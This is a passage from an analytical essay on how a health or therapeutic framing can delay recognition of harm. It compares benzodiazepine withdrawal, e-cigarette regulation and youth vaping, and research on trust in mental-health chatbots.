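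Because tranquilizers were a treatment for anxiety, anxiety after stopping them seemed to show that the drugs had been working. In *Benzodiazepines on Trial*, the psychiatrist Tyrer (1984) described this mistake and said it led doctors to continue treatment when they should have ended it. Lennane thought that withdrawal symptoms might be keeping up to half of patients on the tablets. These accounts by clinicians who treated such patients are the most direct evidence in the history of tranquilizers that a therapeutic framing can delay recognition of harm.

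The framing could mislead people even when the patient had no earlier anxiety that could return. Doctors also prescribed benzodiazepines for backache, period pain and dizzy spells. For those patients, panic after stopping was a new symptom and should have raised suspicion about the drug. Peart complained that doctors often blamed an "underlying problem" instead, so withdrawal seemed to reveal an illness nobody had noticed before.

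Some patients became ill while still taking the tablets. In 1984 the pharmacologist Heather Ashton described 12 patients, 11 of whom had developed agoraphobia, a fear of leaving home or being in public places. According to Lennane, the agoraphobia cleared up in all but two with withdrawal as the only treatment. Ashton's patients had asked for help in stopping, so they were probably worse affected than most users. Still, a doctor who saw agoraphobia in a patient on Valium would have been tempted to raise the dose.

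Doctors can tell withdrawal from relapse by waiting. Lennane wrote that withdrawal symptoms largely subside within three to four weeks, while a returning anxiety disorder persists or gets worse. But a doctor who restarts the drug after five days hasn't waited long enough to tell which one the patient had.

### Blinded studies at ordinary doses

Expecting withdrawal can produce the same symptoms as withdrawal itself, so researchers could not establish dependence just by taking patients off their tablets and asking how they felt. In a study that Tyrer and two colleagues published in 1983, 22% of patients reported withdrawal symptoms when they believed their dose was falling but it had not changed. Researchers needed studies in which patients didn't know whether they were still receiving the drug, and preferably double-blind ones, in which the staff didn't know either.

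In a double-blind study, Tyrer, Rutherford and Huggett (1981) replaced patients' benzodiazepine with either a placebo or propranolol, a drug that slows the heart. Between 27% and 45% of patients had withdrawal symptoms, depending on how strictly withdrawal is defined. Propranolol made the symptoms milder but no less common.

The risk of withdrawal depended heavily on how long patients had taken tranquilizers. *Long-term diazepam therapy and clinical outcome* (1983) reported on 180 chronically anxious outpatients who took 15 to 40 milligrams of diazepam a day. Withdrawal reactions occurred in 5% of those who had taken benzodiazepines continuously for less than eight months and 43% of those who had taken them for longer. The reactions were distressing, but none involved seizures or psychosis, and tapering the dose made them manageable.

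A smaller trial, *Rebound anxiety in anxious patients after abrupt withdrawal of benzodiazepine treatment* (1984), dealt most directly with relapse. It compared anxious patients who had taken a benzodiazepine for four weeks with others who had taken a placebo. The 16 patients who stopped the drug abruptly became more anxious, relative to their pretreatment levels, than the 13 on placebo. Seven of the 16 had anxiety scores at least 10% higher than before treatment. None of the 14 patients who stopped gradually had this rebound. If the original anxiety had merely returned, there would be no reason to expect it to exceed its earlier level only in the group that stopped suddenly, though the groups were very small.

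The other important evidence was that patients had symptoms they had never had before. They found ordinary sounds unbearably loud, heard tunes that nobody was playing, or felt they saw the world through a veil. Some had muscle spasms or seizures. A return of ordinary anxiety does not explain these symptoms. Owen and Tyrer's *Benzodiazepine dependence. A review of the evidence* (1983) ruled out relapse because of these new symptoms and the syndrome's short course, commonly 5 to 15 days.

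Researchers already had the technology for all of this in 1961. By then, Hollister and colleagues had switched patients to a placebo without their knowledge. Researchers took two decades to do this systematically with ordinary patients on ordinary doses, perhaps because so few people thought there was anything to find.

Even after these studies, nobody could say exactly how common normal-dose dependence was. Every patient in one specialist clinic had withdrawal symptoms, but all of them had already tried to stop and failed. In a 1992 literature review, King gave a range of 30% to 100% among people who tried to stop or cut down, depending on the definition.

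### Why doctors defended the drugs

Doctors had good reasons to prescribe benzodiazepines. In the 1983 diazepam trial, many patients continued to benefit, and the drug's effect on anxiety did not wear off over 22 weeks, which is evidence against the committee's doubts about treatment beyond four months. Benzodiazepines were also safer than barbiturates in overdose. Even Peart accepted this, although he attributed about 300 British deaths a year to benzodiazepines.

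Most patients did not behave like addicts. Farnsworth (1990), in *Benzodiazepine Abuse and Dependence*, wrote that people who took the drugs for a medical illness rarely increased their dose, and that doctors prescribed 80% of benzodiazepines for six months or less. In a survey that King cited, 79% of long-term daytime users found the tablets helpful. Tyrer, who had done as much as anyone to show that normal doses could cause dependence, thought that more than half of regular users in ordinary practice could stop without important symptoms. He opposed banning benzodiazepines, partly because patients might turn to alcohol instead.

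Steady doses also made dependence harder to see. Doctors expected a dependent patient to demand higher and higher doses, as people addicted to opiates do. A woman who took the same two tablets every day for ten years looked like a treatment success, and her dependence showed only if she stopped.

Doctors who suspected relapse were sometimes right. In a follow-up of long-term users two to five years after withdrawal, a quarter of those who had stayed off the drugs had moderate to marked anxiety. King also noted that some patients might prefer to blame withdrawal because they feared anxiety would make them seem weak. By 1984 Tyrer was seeing more varied and more severe symptoms than he had two years earlier, and wondered whether publicity had led people to call any strange feeling a withdrawal reaction.

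### The warnings of 1988 and 2020

The British public heard about dependence before the government gave doctors a clear warning. Malcolm Lader, a psychiatrist who studied withdrawal, discussed the dangers in two television programs in 1980. Prescriptions were already falling, and by 1985 they were 16% below their 1979 peak.

The clear warning came in January 1988, when the Committee on Safety of Medicines sent prescribing doctors a bulletin titled *Benzodiazepines, Dependence and Withdrawal Symptoms*. It said that withdrawal symptoms could follow normal doses taken for short periods, and that they were sometimes hard to distinguish from the original illness. The committee advised doctors to prescribe the drugs for anxiety only when it was severe, and for no more than two to four weeks, but doctors were free to ignore this advice. The government had imposed legal controls in 1986, but Behan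 says it did so to comply with a United Nations convention, without assessing the drugs' risks.

The recognition lag depends on which report counts as the first. The 1988 warning came 27 years after Hollister's study, but that study involved extreme doses, so one could instead start from a later report. The warning came 21 years after the 1967 report in the *British Medical Journal* and ten years after a 1978 American study of withdrawal from therapeutic doses of diazepam. Each lag is eight years shorter if measured to the committee's partial warning in 1980.

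Companies sold ephedra outside the system for approving medicines, and it was banned about ten years after the first reports of harm. Benzodiazepines were sold openly as medicines, yet by most counts they took at least as long to receive even a clear warning. This weakens the idea that recognition is slow because products avoid review. But the two harms are very different, since a heart attack is sudden and unmistakable, while dependence resembles the illness the drug was supposed to treat.

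In the United States, the FDA (2020) required manufacturers to update the boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on every benzodiazepine. The new text had to cover physical dependence, which the agency said could develop within days to weeks of steady use, "even as prescribed". The FDA acknowledged that existing prescribing information did not adequately warn of these risks. The update came 60 years after Librium's approval, but according to Behan, American product information for Ativan already had proper addiction warnings in 1978, when the British data sheet contained much less on the subject.

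The confusion between withdrawal and relapse has continued despite the warnings. Horowitz, Lamberson and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacological principles for safe benzodiazepine and Z-drug dose reduction*, say that doctors may still mistake withdrawal for a relapse or a new psychiatric disorder, and so prolong treatment unnecessarily. They estimate that about 8 million Americans take benzodiazepines long term. A 2025 joint guideline from ten US medical societies generally recommends tapering by cutting the daily dose by 5% to 10% every two to four weeks. Horowitz and colleagues favor progressively smaller cuts, because at low doses even a small reduction has a large effect on the brain. No randomized trial has compared the two methods.

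## Did the promise of quitting smoking shield vaping?

Roche could truthfully say that Valium was safer than barbiturates in overdose. E-cigarette makers can make an even stronger comparison with cigarettes, since about two in three long-term smokers die of a tobacco-related illness, according to a British charity quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026). An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine and flavorings, into a vapor. It burns no tobacco, so the vapor lacks most of the cancer-causing byproducts in cigarette smoke. But nicotine is addictive, and American officials have worried most about dependence among teenagers, including some who might never have smoked.

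At least one early vaping seller in the United States went to court to argue that it had made no health promise. If such a promise had shielded vaping from scrutiny, one would expect the early sellers to have made it prominently.

### Sottera v. FDA

NJOY, the trading name of Sottera, Inc., began importing e-cigarettes in 2007. In April 2009 the FDA refused entry to one of its shipments because the products appeared to be unapproved combinations of a drug and a device. NJOY joined another importer's lawsuit, saying that it sold e-cigarettes for "smoking pleasure" and made no claim that they treated anything or helped people quit. In *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with NJOY.

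The FDA had a plausible case for regulating e-cigarettes as drugs. A product is legally a drug if its maker intends it to treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, and nicotine affects the body. In 1987 the agency had used its drug powers against the Favor Smokeless Cigarette, a small tube of inhalable nicotine sold without health claims, and apparently nobody challenged the action.

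The obstacle was *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*, a Supreme Court decision from 2000. The FDA had tried to regulate ordinary cigarettes as devices that deliver nicotine, and the Supreme Court stopped it with this argument:

1. The FDA can approve a drug or device only if it is safe and effective for its intended use.
2. The FDA had itself found tobacco products to be dangerous, so it would have to ban them.
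3. Congress had passed six laws on tobacco since 1965, all of which assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale.
4. Congress therefore cannot have meant the FDA's drug powers to cover tobacco products sold without therapeutic claims.

Congress responded in 2009 with the Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA separate powers over any product "made or derived from tobacco", unless the product is legally a drug or device.

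E-cigarettes contain no tobacco leaf, so the appeals court had to decide whether the 2000 decision applied to them. Two of the three judges held that it covered every tobacco product sold without therapeutic claims, and that NJOY's e-cigarettes counted as tobacco products because their nicotine came from tobacco plants.

The third judge, Merrick Garland, disagreed with this reading, pointing out that it would make a syringe of nicotine a tobacco product. He also thought the Supreme Court's argument failed at the second step, because the FDA had already approved nicotine gum and patches as safe and would have no need to ban a tobacco-free product. But he reached the same result from the wording of the 2009 act, since NJOY's nicotine was "derived from" tobacco.

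The FDA still follows the resulting rule, as FDA's *Tobacco Product Regulation* explains: a product made or derived from tobacco is a drug or device if the company markets it for therapeutic purposes, and otherwise a tobacco product. (Intended use also matters for software, but the judges limited this decision to tobacco.)

The case concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court never settled whether NJOY's marketing was free of therapeutic claims. The lower court had called the evidence on that question meager. It had also noted that the FDA cited no evidence that e-cigarettes had harmed anyone. The appeals judges gave more weight to the FDA's ability to use its new tobacco powers to deal with any harm that emerged.

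### Why federal control came so late

The FDA could not immediately use those powers on e-cigarettes. The 2009 act initially applied to cigarettes and a few other traditional products, and the FDA had to write a rule to extend it to anything else, which it did not finish until 2016. For more than five years after the decision, a company could sell e-cigarettes nationwide without telling the FDA what was in them, as long as it did not market them as a treatment.

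Students had taken up vaping well before then. Since 2014, more American middle and high school students have reported using e-cigarettes than any other tobacco product, as Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer (2026) note in *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025*. Officials could see this in their own survey but had little legal power to act.

NJOY avoided medical review because it did not promise to help people quit. If it had, it would have needed to prove its product safe and effective, as the makers of nicotine gum did. The FDA told the court that an e-cigarette maker might well be able to meet that standard. These early years therefore give little support to the hypothesis that a health promise delays recognition of harm. The case does show that a company can avoid medical review by disclaiming a medical purpose, but the hypothesis concerns companies that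 disclaim one while still implying a benefit.

The public might not have been better off if the FDA had won. E-cigarettes would probably have stayed off the legal market until a company completed the necessary trials. That might have kept many teenagers away from nicotine, but smokers would have had to wait years for a product that helps some of them quit.

E-cigarettes remained loosely regulated even after a 2016 rule required them to have FDA authorization. The agency let products already on the market stay there while their makers prepared applications. This policy is called enforcement discretion, a regulator's stated choice not to enforce rules that legally apply. Juul, which became the dominant American brand, had been on sale since 2015 and stayed on sale under this policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes JUUL Labs ENDS Products for U.S. Market* (2025).

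In July 2017 the FDA postponed the deadline for e-cigarette applications to 2022, explaining that it wanted to encourage products that might be less dangerous than cigarettes. A federal judge overturned the postponement in 2019, after youth vaping had surged. The health promise does seem to have given the industry more time. But the FDA knew that nicotine was addictive and that teenagers were vaping. It postponed the deadline because it thought the promise was partly true, not because it had failed to notice a harm.

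### "Make the Switch"

Juul did not leave health out of its marketing for long. By 2019 it was presenting its product as a way for adults to stop smoking, under the slogan "Make the switch", as reported in Los Angeles Times' *Juul illegally called its e-cigarette safer than smoking, FDA says*. "Switch" was a useful word. It suggested much of what "quit" would have suggested, without saying outright that Juul treated an addiction. The law treats the same e-cigarette in three ways, depending on how the company sells it:

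| Example of a promise | Legal class | What the company needs from the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| "Helps you quit smoking" | Drug or device | Approval, based on proof that it is safe and effective |
| "Less harmful than cigarettes" | Modified risk tobacco product | An order permitting sale on that basis, supported by scientific evidence |
| "Smoking pleasure" | Ordinary tobacco product | Nothing before 2016, marketing authorization since |

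The middle row covers explicit and implied reduced-harm claims, and anything else a company does that would reasonably lead consumers to believe that its product is safer.

In the most notorious example, a Juul representative spoke at a school assembly on mental health and addiction, according to students who testified at a congressional hearing in July 2019. The FDA's *Warning Letter JUUL Labs, Inc* (2019) quotes their testimony that he called Juul "totally safe" and said the FDA was about to declare it "99% safer than cigarettes". One student testified that the representative had advised him to mention Juul to a friend addicted to nicotine, because it would be better for the friend than smoking.

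These are the students' recollections, and two of their mothers had co-founded a group that campaigns against vaping. Juul said that its school programs were meant to discourage underage use and that it had ended them in September 2018. The company made a similar but milder claim in its own writing. When a mother complained that Juul had sold its products to her child, the company sent her a letter in which its chief executive said that Juul gave smokers satisfaction "without the combustion and the harm associated with it".

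A reduced-harm claim is true only relative to what the user would otherwise do. "Safer than cigarettes" is useful information for a man who smokes a pack a day. It is irrelevant to a fifteen-year-old who doesn't smoke, but it sounds like a claim that the product is safe.

On September 9, 2019, the FDA warned Juul that it had broken the law by selling its products as modified risk products without permission, citing the school talk and the chief executive's letter. In a second letter to the company, the FDA asked for evidence about the "Make the Switch" campaign and a "Switching Program" that Juul had presented to the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe. The agency was concerned that both implied lower risk, but had not concluded that they broke the law.

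The FDA did not need to show that Juul's claims were false. By 2019 a company needed permission even to make a claim that most experts thought was roughly right, whereas in 1911 the Supreme Court had let a seller market a worthless cancer cure under a false label. Still, the warning came four years after Juul's launch, and a warning letter is not legally binding, although the FDA can take companies that do not comply to court.

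### How many teenagers vape?

An annual federal survey counts students as current users if they vaped in the past 30 days. Among high school students, current use rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 20.8% in 2018. Among middle and high school students combined, it peaked at 20.0% in 2019 and had fallen to 5.2% by 2025, according to a chart of the survey's results by ALCS (2026), part of the tobacco company Altria. FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey*, a summary of the newest published results, gives the same 2025 figure.

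That 5.2% represents about 1.44 million students. Among high school students, the rate was 7.1%, about a third of the 2018 level. Seaman Jones and colleagues found that 27.5% of current users, or some 390,000 students, vaped every day, and many of them are presumably dependent. Nearly nine in ten current users used flavors other than tobacco. The most popular brand was Geek Bar, and Juul was no longer among the top five. Only 36% of the schools approached took part in the survey, so the true rate could be somewhat different, but only an enormous error could hide a return to the 2019 level.

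The survey is probably why officials reacted fairly quickly once use took off. The FDA demanded documents from Juul in April 2018 and inspected its headquarters that September. With tranquilizers, British officials had relied on doctors to recognize and record dependence. The vaping survey recorded what students said they used, so a rise could show up even if no student or doctor reported a problem.

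It is much harder to say how much health claims contributed to the rise. Juul also had sweet flavors, social media promotion and a nicotine formula that a witness at the hearing said masked the harshness. The FDA said some youth use appeared to result directly from Juul's design, promotion and outreach, but did not separate the effect of the safety claims from the rest. A few talks in schools cannot have reached most of the students who took up vaping.

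### The lung injuries of 2019

In the summer of 2019, American hospitals began admitting people with severe lung damage. Many were young and previously healthy, and all had vaped. In its September announcement about Juul, the FDA referred to "respiratory illnesses associated with vaping". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suggested that people consider avoiding all e-cigarettes while it investigated.

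Most of the patients had vaped THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis, often from cartridges bought informally or on the black market. Some suppliers had diluted the cannabis oil with vitamin E acetate, a thick oil that is safe in skin cream but apparently harmful when inhaled. Investigators found vitamin E acetate in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and from none of 99 healthy people, some of whom used nicotine e-cigarettes. By February 2020 the CDC had counted 2,807 hospitalizations and deaths, including 68 deaths, and had withdrawn its general advice against nicotine e-cigarettes for adults. It did not rule out other causes, because about one patient in seven reported using only nicotine products, though some of them may have been unwilling to admit using an illegal drug.

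Doctors had often failed to blame tranquilizers for withdrawal symptoms, but in 2019 much of the public made the opposite mistake and blamed nicotine e-cigarettes for injuries caused mainly by something else. The word "vaping" described how the patients had inhaled the substance without identifying it.

As with Elixir Sulfanilamide, a reputation for safety did not prevent people from recognizing a sudden, severe harm. Many people already believed vaping was safer than smoking, yet investigators linked the injuries to vaping within weeks.

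Wrongly blaming a product also does harm, because smokers who think vaping is just as dangerous as smoking have little reason to switch. In a British survey published in July 2026, 54% of adults thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking. This shows that the public can overestimate the risks of a product with a health promise as well as underestimate them, though the American outbreak seven years earlier is unlikely to explain the British result.

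### Do e-cigarettes help people quit?

E-cigarettes do help people quit smoking, although most people who try them for this purpose go on smoking. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, last updated its review *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* in August 2026. The review covers 80 studies with 29,861 adult smokers. Of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes, 8 to 10 stop smoking for at least six months, compared with 6 of every 100 who use nicotine replacement such as patches or gum, and 5 of every 100 who get counseling alone or no help.

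Cochrane is confident about the comparison with nicotine replacement, which is based on 11 studies and 4,114 people. It is less sure about the comparison with counseling or no help, because participants knew what they were getting. The trials found no sign of serious short-term harm, but longer and larger ones are needed. A pharmacist told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the review does not establish that vaping works better than the best form of nicotine replacement, which combines a patch with a faster-acting product and counseling.

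People who use e-cigarettes to quit smoking often keep using nicotine. Cochrane's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025), a summary of the previous update, reports that 54% of them were still vaping at six months. Former smokers are probably better off vaping than smoking. But the trials recruited adults who already smoked, so they can't show whether the benefit to smokers outweighs the harm to teenagers who start with e-cigarettes.

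Britain has embraced vaping as a way to quit smoking more openly than the United States has. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, an overview of 14 reviews, cites the United Kingdom as an example of a country that considers e-cigarettes a tool for quitting, while uncertainty remains internationally about whether the benefits outweigh the harms. John Britton, an epidemiologist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to updated review looking at vaping for smoking cessation* (2026), said that stop-smoking services should promote vaping as an option. British law caps the nicotine in e-cigarettes at 20 milligrams per milliliter, less than half the strength of Juul's 5% pods in America.

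The argument continues in Britain despite this approach. The charity Asthma + Lung UK accepts that vapes help people quit, but it wants urgent action on flavors and packaging that appeal to children.

### The FDA's decisions on Juul and Glas

For each product, the FDA now has to weigh the benefit to smokers against the risk to young people. It banned Juul's products in 2022 but suspended the ban a month later when the company appealed (Reuters, *US FDA approves Juul's tobacco and menthol e-cigarettes*, 2025). It rescinded the ban in 2024.

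On July 17, 2025, the FDA authorized the Juul device and four tobacco and menthol pods. Juul had submitted a two-year study in which many adults switched completely from cigarettes. The agency stressed that authorization did not mean the products were safe or "FDA approved". Several senators were unpersuaded and, in a letter published by Senator Durbin's office (2025), held Juul responsible for addicting millions of children, many of whom would never have smoked.

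The FDA went further in May 2026, when it authorized flavors other than tobacco and menthol for the first time. The device, made by a company called Glas, works only near a paired phone and only after the user proves their age with a government ID. Its app also runs random biometric checks. Because this lock made youth use unlikely, the FDA did not require Glas to show that its fruit flavors helped smokers more than tobacco flavor did.

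ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) reported that, in the company's data, smokers who used the mango and blueberry pods were not significantly more likely to switch from cigarettes than those who used a tobacco flavor. The FDA's memo on the decision was six pages long and omitted the number of smokers in the study, while its memo on Juul's menthol products was more than 90 pages. The lack of extra benefit matters less if the lock keeps teenagers from using the pods, but the FDA is relying heavily on the lock, and few teenagers have had a chance to get around it yet.

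In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA's repeated rejections of flavored e-cigarettes amounted to a rule, which it should have opened to public comment, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*. Later that month the FDA authorized an updated device, JUUL2, with tobacco and menthol pods. At six weeks, 28% to 49% of smokers using the menthol pods had stopped smoking, compared with 20% to 35% of those using the tobacco pods. Many quitters relapse after six weeks, so these figures are not comparable with Cochrane's six-month rates.

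JUUL2's age-verification system is optional. According to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026), Juul has paid roughly $3 billion to settle lawsuits over teenagers' use of its products and now plans to seek authorization for more flavors, which it says it will aim at adults.

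## How can a therapeutic framing delay the recognition of harm?

In the histories of soothing syrup, tranquilizers and vaping, health promises seem to have caused delay at different points, sometimes when users or doctors interpreted a symptom and sometimes when officials decided whether to act. These cases, and the literature on chatbots, suggest five mechanisms:

1. Blaming the illness. A user who was already ill gets worse, and everyone assumes that the illness is responsible. Nobody reports a harm because nobody thinks there has been one.
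2. Lowered vigilance. People who trust a product, or expect it to work, look less carefully for signs that it is hurting them.
3. A flattering comparison. The product is safer than something worse, or better than no care at all, so people stop asking how safe it is.
4. Critics who seem to be denying people help. Anyone who wants to restrict the product has to argue against its grateful users.
5. No duty to collect reports. If the product is not legally medical, its maker need not gather complaints, and nobody puts the separate cases side by side.

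The evidence for these explanations is very uneven. Psychologists have run experiments on vigilance for twenty years, but the claim about critics is based on a few historical episodes.

### Blaming the illness

In an example with invented numbers, a million anxious people use Tansy, the imaginary chatbot. Without Tansy, 50,000 of them (5%) would get worse in any month. Tansy raises that number to 55,000 (5.5%). A doctor who blames the anxiety disorder in each of these cases will be right ten times out of eleven, even though Tansy has harmed 5,000 people in a month.

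Examining individual cases more carefully would not help much, because the 5,000 look just like the other 50,000. Even with a complete list of all 55,000, nobody could say whether that was a lot. The company could truthfully advertise that 94.5% of its users did not get worse.

Only a comparison group reveals the harm. If a million similar people didn't use Tansy and 50,000 of them got worse, the difference would be clear. The two groups have to be similar, and random assignment is the surest way to achieve that. Without it, the comparison could mislead, because some people may download an anxiety app when they are already getting worse. The trial would also need roughly 31,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

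If *r*₀ is the share of people who would get worse anyway, and *r*₁ is the share who get worse with the product, then the product causes (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁ of the cases. For Tansy that is 0.5 / 5.5, or one in eleven. The proportion stays below half until the product doubles the rate at which people get worse. If Tansy raised that rate from 5% to 9.9%, it would harm 49,000 people a month, and a doctor who always blamed the illness would still be right slightly more than half the time.

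A harm is much easier to see when its symptoms are otherwise rare. Suppose that Tansy instead gave 5,000 users a symptom that only 50 of the million would otherwise have had. Then 99% of the cases would be due to Tansy, and doctors would soon start to wonder what their patients had in common. Elixir Sulfanilamide caused this kind of harm. People who took it for sore throats stopped producing urine, which a sore throat does not normally cause.

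The same arithmetic applies to products that make no health promise, which weakens this mechanism as an argument about framing. If a million anxious people talked to a general-purpose chatbot, their doctors would have the same difficulty separating the chatbot's effects from the illness. Framing matters only if it attracts more people who are ill or makes doctors more likely to suspect the illness. Both seem likely when the product has a medical purpose, as tranquilizers did, but the size of the effect is unknown.

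People may also give a remedy too much credit when they improve. In an experiment reported in *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, 200 people read about a tired nurse who started taking vitamin B12 although his B12 levels were normal. Of the half who read that he felt better the next week, 80% recommended that he continue, compared with 33% of those who read that he felt unchanged. A user who credits Tansy with her good weeks and blames anxiety for her bad ones would never gather evidence against Tansy. But the experiment tested only whether people credit a remedy for improvement, because the nurse didn't feel worse in either version.

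She may not learn of her mistake from other people's experiences. In *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments*, de Barra compared outcomes in online product reviews with those in clinical trials, and attributed some of the public's excessive faith in medicines to people reporting some outcomes more often than others.

### Do advertisements for remedies make people careless?

The best-known experiments on vigilance are about smoking and debt. Bolton, Cohen and Bloom (2006), in *Does Marketing Products as Remedies Create "Get Out of Jail Free Cards"?*, studied advertising for "remedies", products marketed as making a risk less likely or less severe. They suspected that smokers who heard about a nicotine patch would feel freer to keep smoking.

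Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, described an early version of the research. Students aged 18 to 21 saw either a message for a nicotine replacement product or one that urged quitting, then rated the risks of smoking and their own intentions. After the product message, smokers thought smoking was less dangerous and less addictive, while non-smokers thought it was more dangerous. Messages about debt consolidation loans had a similar effect, lowering perceived risk among students who felt at risk of overspending and raising it among those who did not.

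*"Remedy" Ads May be Hazardous to Your Health* (Morin, 2006) describes a test in which some participants read about an aid to quitting smoking and others read about how to quit unaided. Those who read about the aid saw smoking as less risky and said they were less likely to quit, and the effect was strongest in the heaviest smokers. Further tests used advertisements for nicotine patches, a debt program and a diet aid. People who had the problem an advertisement addressed became more inclined to continue the bad habit, even when they doubted the advertisement.

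Morin reports that non-smokers also came to see smoking as less risky, which conflicts with the Wharton account. The difference may arise because non-smokers in the test he describes had to imagine that they smoked. The two accounts agree about the people most at risk.

The main problem with using these experiments to study delay is that they measured how dangerous people thought smoking was, while the harm at issue here is analogous to harm from the patch. An advertisement for Tansy might lead a depressed man to take his depression less seriously and put off seeing a doctor. That would be bad for him, but it differs from failing to notice that Tansy is making him worse.

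The effect has not always appeared with real advertisements either. In *Looking for boomerang effects* (2006), researchers randomly assigned 718 teenagers aged 14 to 16 to watch four television advertisements for nicotine replacement, the quit-smoking drug Zyban, a telephone quitline or sun protection. The advertisements for quit-smoking products did not change the teenagers' view of the health risks or their intentions to smoke. Those who saw the nicotine replacement advertisements thought quitting was easier than those who saw the sun protection ones did, but this difference came mostly from non-smokers who were unlikely to start anyway.

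*Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements Can Paradoxically Increase Intentions to Adopt Lifestyle Changes* (Mathur, Gould and Khazeni, 2016) reports a similar test on 819 American adults. Some watched one of six real television advertisements for drugs to treat high cholesterol, diabetes or depression, and others watched nothing. Viewers rated lifestyle changes as slightly less effective, relative to drugs, than non-viewers did. But when asked what they would do if they had the disease, viewers leaned slightly more toward lifestyle changes. Each effect accounted for less than 1% of the variation in answers, and people with the relevant bad habits did not react more strongly.

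One possible reason is that real drug advertisements often show people exercising. In the Lipitor advertisement, a cyclist said he was eating better and exercising more as well as taking the drug. The text advertisement in an earlier experiment by Bolton's group did not mention lifestyle. I therefore put little weight on the large effects from artificial advertisements when predicting how a real campaign for a chatbot would affect its users.

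### Drugs and supplements

The next experiments raise a different difficulty, because they suggest that a softer health claim makes people *less* careless than a medical one. Bolton, Reed and colleagues (2008), in *How Does Drug and Supplement Marketing Affect a Healthy Lifestyle?*, compared products that differed only in whether the researchers called them drugs or supplements. Knowledge at Wharton gives the details of several experiments:

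- Sixty-six people read an advertisement for a fat-fighting remedy, then imagined taking it and going out to dinner. Those who had read about a drug judged the food to be less fatty than those who had read about a supplement. Among people with a poor body image, the drug group also tended to choose more high-fat dishes.
- At a veterans' hospital, 185 patients at risk of heart disease read about a cholesterol remedy. The more effective the drug sounded, the more risks they were willing to take with their diet. With a supplement, effectiveness made no difference.

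Bolton and her colleagues think drugs have this effect for two reasons. A drug makes the risk seem smaller, so healthy habits seem less important. It also makes people think of poor health, which makes them feel less able to keep up those habits. The second reason has little to do with trust. Patients already taking cholesterol medicine showed less of the effect, perhaps because they had received counseling. *The perils of marketing weight-management remedies and the role of health literacy*, by Bolton, Bhattacharjee and Reed, reports three later studies in which drug marketing again encouraged unhealthy behavior and supplement marketing did not.

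A wellness app resembles a supplement more than a drug. If users react to it as they do to supplements, calling Tansy a wellness app should make them less complacent than calling it a treatment for anxiety. In that case, a long delay in recognizing harm from wellness products would be more likely to happen because the products avoided review than because users trusted them as treatments.

There are reasons to be cautious about this. In another experiment in the series, the researchers asked 81 people to explain what drugs and supplements were. Only 18% mentioned that the law regulates them differently, and some of those wrongly believed that supplements also need FDA approval. So most people do not infer from a supplement label that nobody has checked the product. Bolton also remarked that people choose supplements largely on faith and "figure that it can't hurt". Someone with that attitude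 might keep up her diet and daily walk but never suspect that the supplement could be harming her. The experiments measured diet and exercise, but not whether people suspected the product of causing harm.

### Therapeutic misconception

The term "therapeutic misconception" comes from medical research ethics. It describes a patient who joins a trial, often because her own doctor suggested it, and assumes that her treatment is chosen to be best for her. The trial actually follows a fixed plan designed to produce knowledge, and she cannot properly consent without understanding this.

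Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon's *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* applies the idea to chatbots and describes four ways in which users could come to expect too much:

- The marketing borrows the language of therapy, even when the company labels the app as non-therapeutic.
- The user forms a bond with the chatbot like the working relationship between patient and therapist, though the chatbot cannot share in it.
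- Biased design produces poor or harmful advice for some groups, while the user goes on expecting to benefit.
- The user feels that she is taking charge of her own health, when she may be becoming more isolated and getting less of the support a therapist would give.

Their main illustration is an invented patient, Jane, who travels about two hours a week to see a therapist for depression and anxiety. After she loses her job, the therapist suggests meeting less often and using a $10-a-month chatbot between sessions to track her mood and offer CBT exercises. Jane improves and comes to confide in the chatbot more than she did in the therapist. A few months later, a new job leaves her anxious, and she tells the chatbot that she has thought of suicide. It offers exercises, reading and helpline numbers, as its developers intended, and alerts the therapist, who calls her. Jane is disappointed that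 the chatbot could not do more.

The story explains the misconception well, but it does not show delayed recognition. Jane discovers the chatbot's limits as soon as she has a crisis, and a professional learns of the crisis at once. Delay would be more likely if a user had no therapist and her chatbot gave her slightly bad advice for a year.

Some users trust these products in ways that could hide a harm. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, a diary study, one participant trusted Woebot because it would "not speak out" about what they had told it. Another thought it seemed very private and did not worry about leaks. The Conversation warned that users might expect the same confidentiality as from a health professional. If a company misused their conversations, even vigilant users would probably have no way of noticing. For most other harms, it is plausible but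 untested that the misconception delays complaints.

### Experiments on how an AI is described

Several recent experiments have varied the description of a chatbot. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), 148 students imagined messaging a "Coach/Counselor Bot" and a "Friend/Companion Bot", and picked the qualities that mattered most in each. They associated the coach with professionalism, reliability, trustworthiness and safety, and the friend with warmth and humor. In the interviews by Cooper and colleagues, experts similarly gave safety a lower priority when they compared a chatbot to a nutritional supplement. Perhaps people do not think to ask whether a friend is safe. However, the students were describing what they wanted from each bot, so their answers do not show how closely they would watch it.

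*Bridging the Human–AI Trust Gap* (Wang, Yin and Lv, 2026) reports five experiments with 1,000 people in China. In the first, 200 people read about a fictitious counseling service. The researchers told half that an AI would provide the counseling and half that a human expert would. People expected the AI to help less, and their overall attitude on a seven-point scale averaged 5.1 for the AI and 6.0 for the human. So a promise of counseling does not make people trust an AI as they would a professional.

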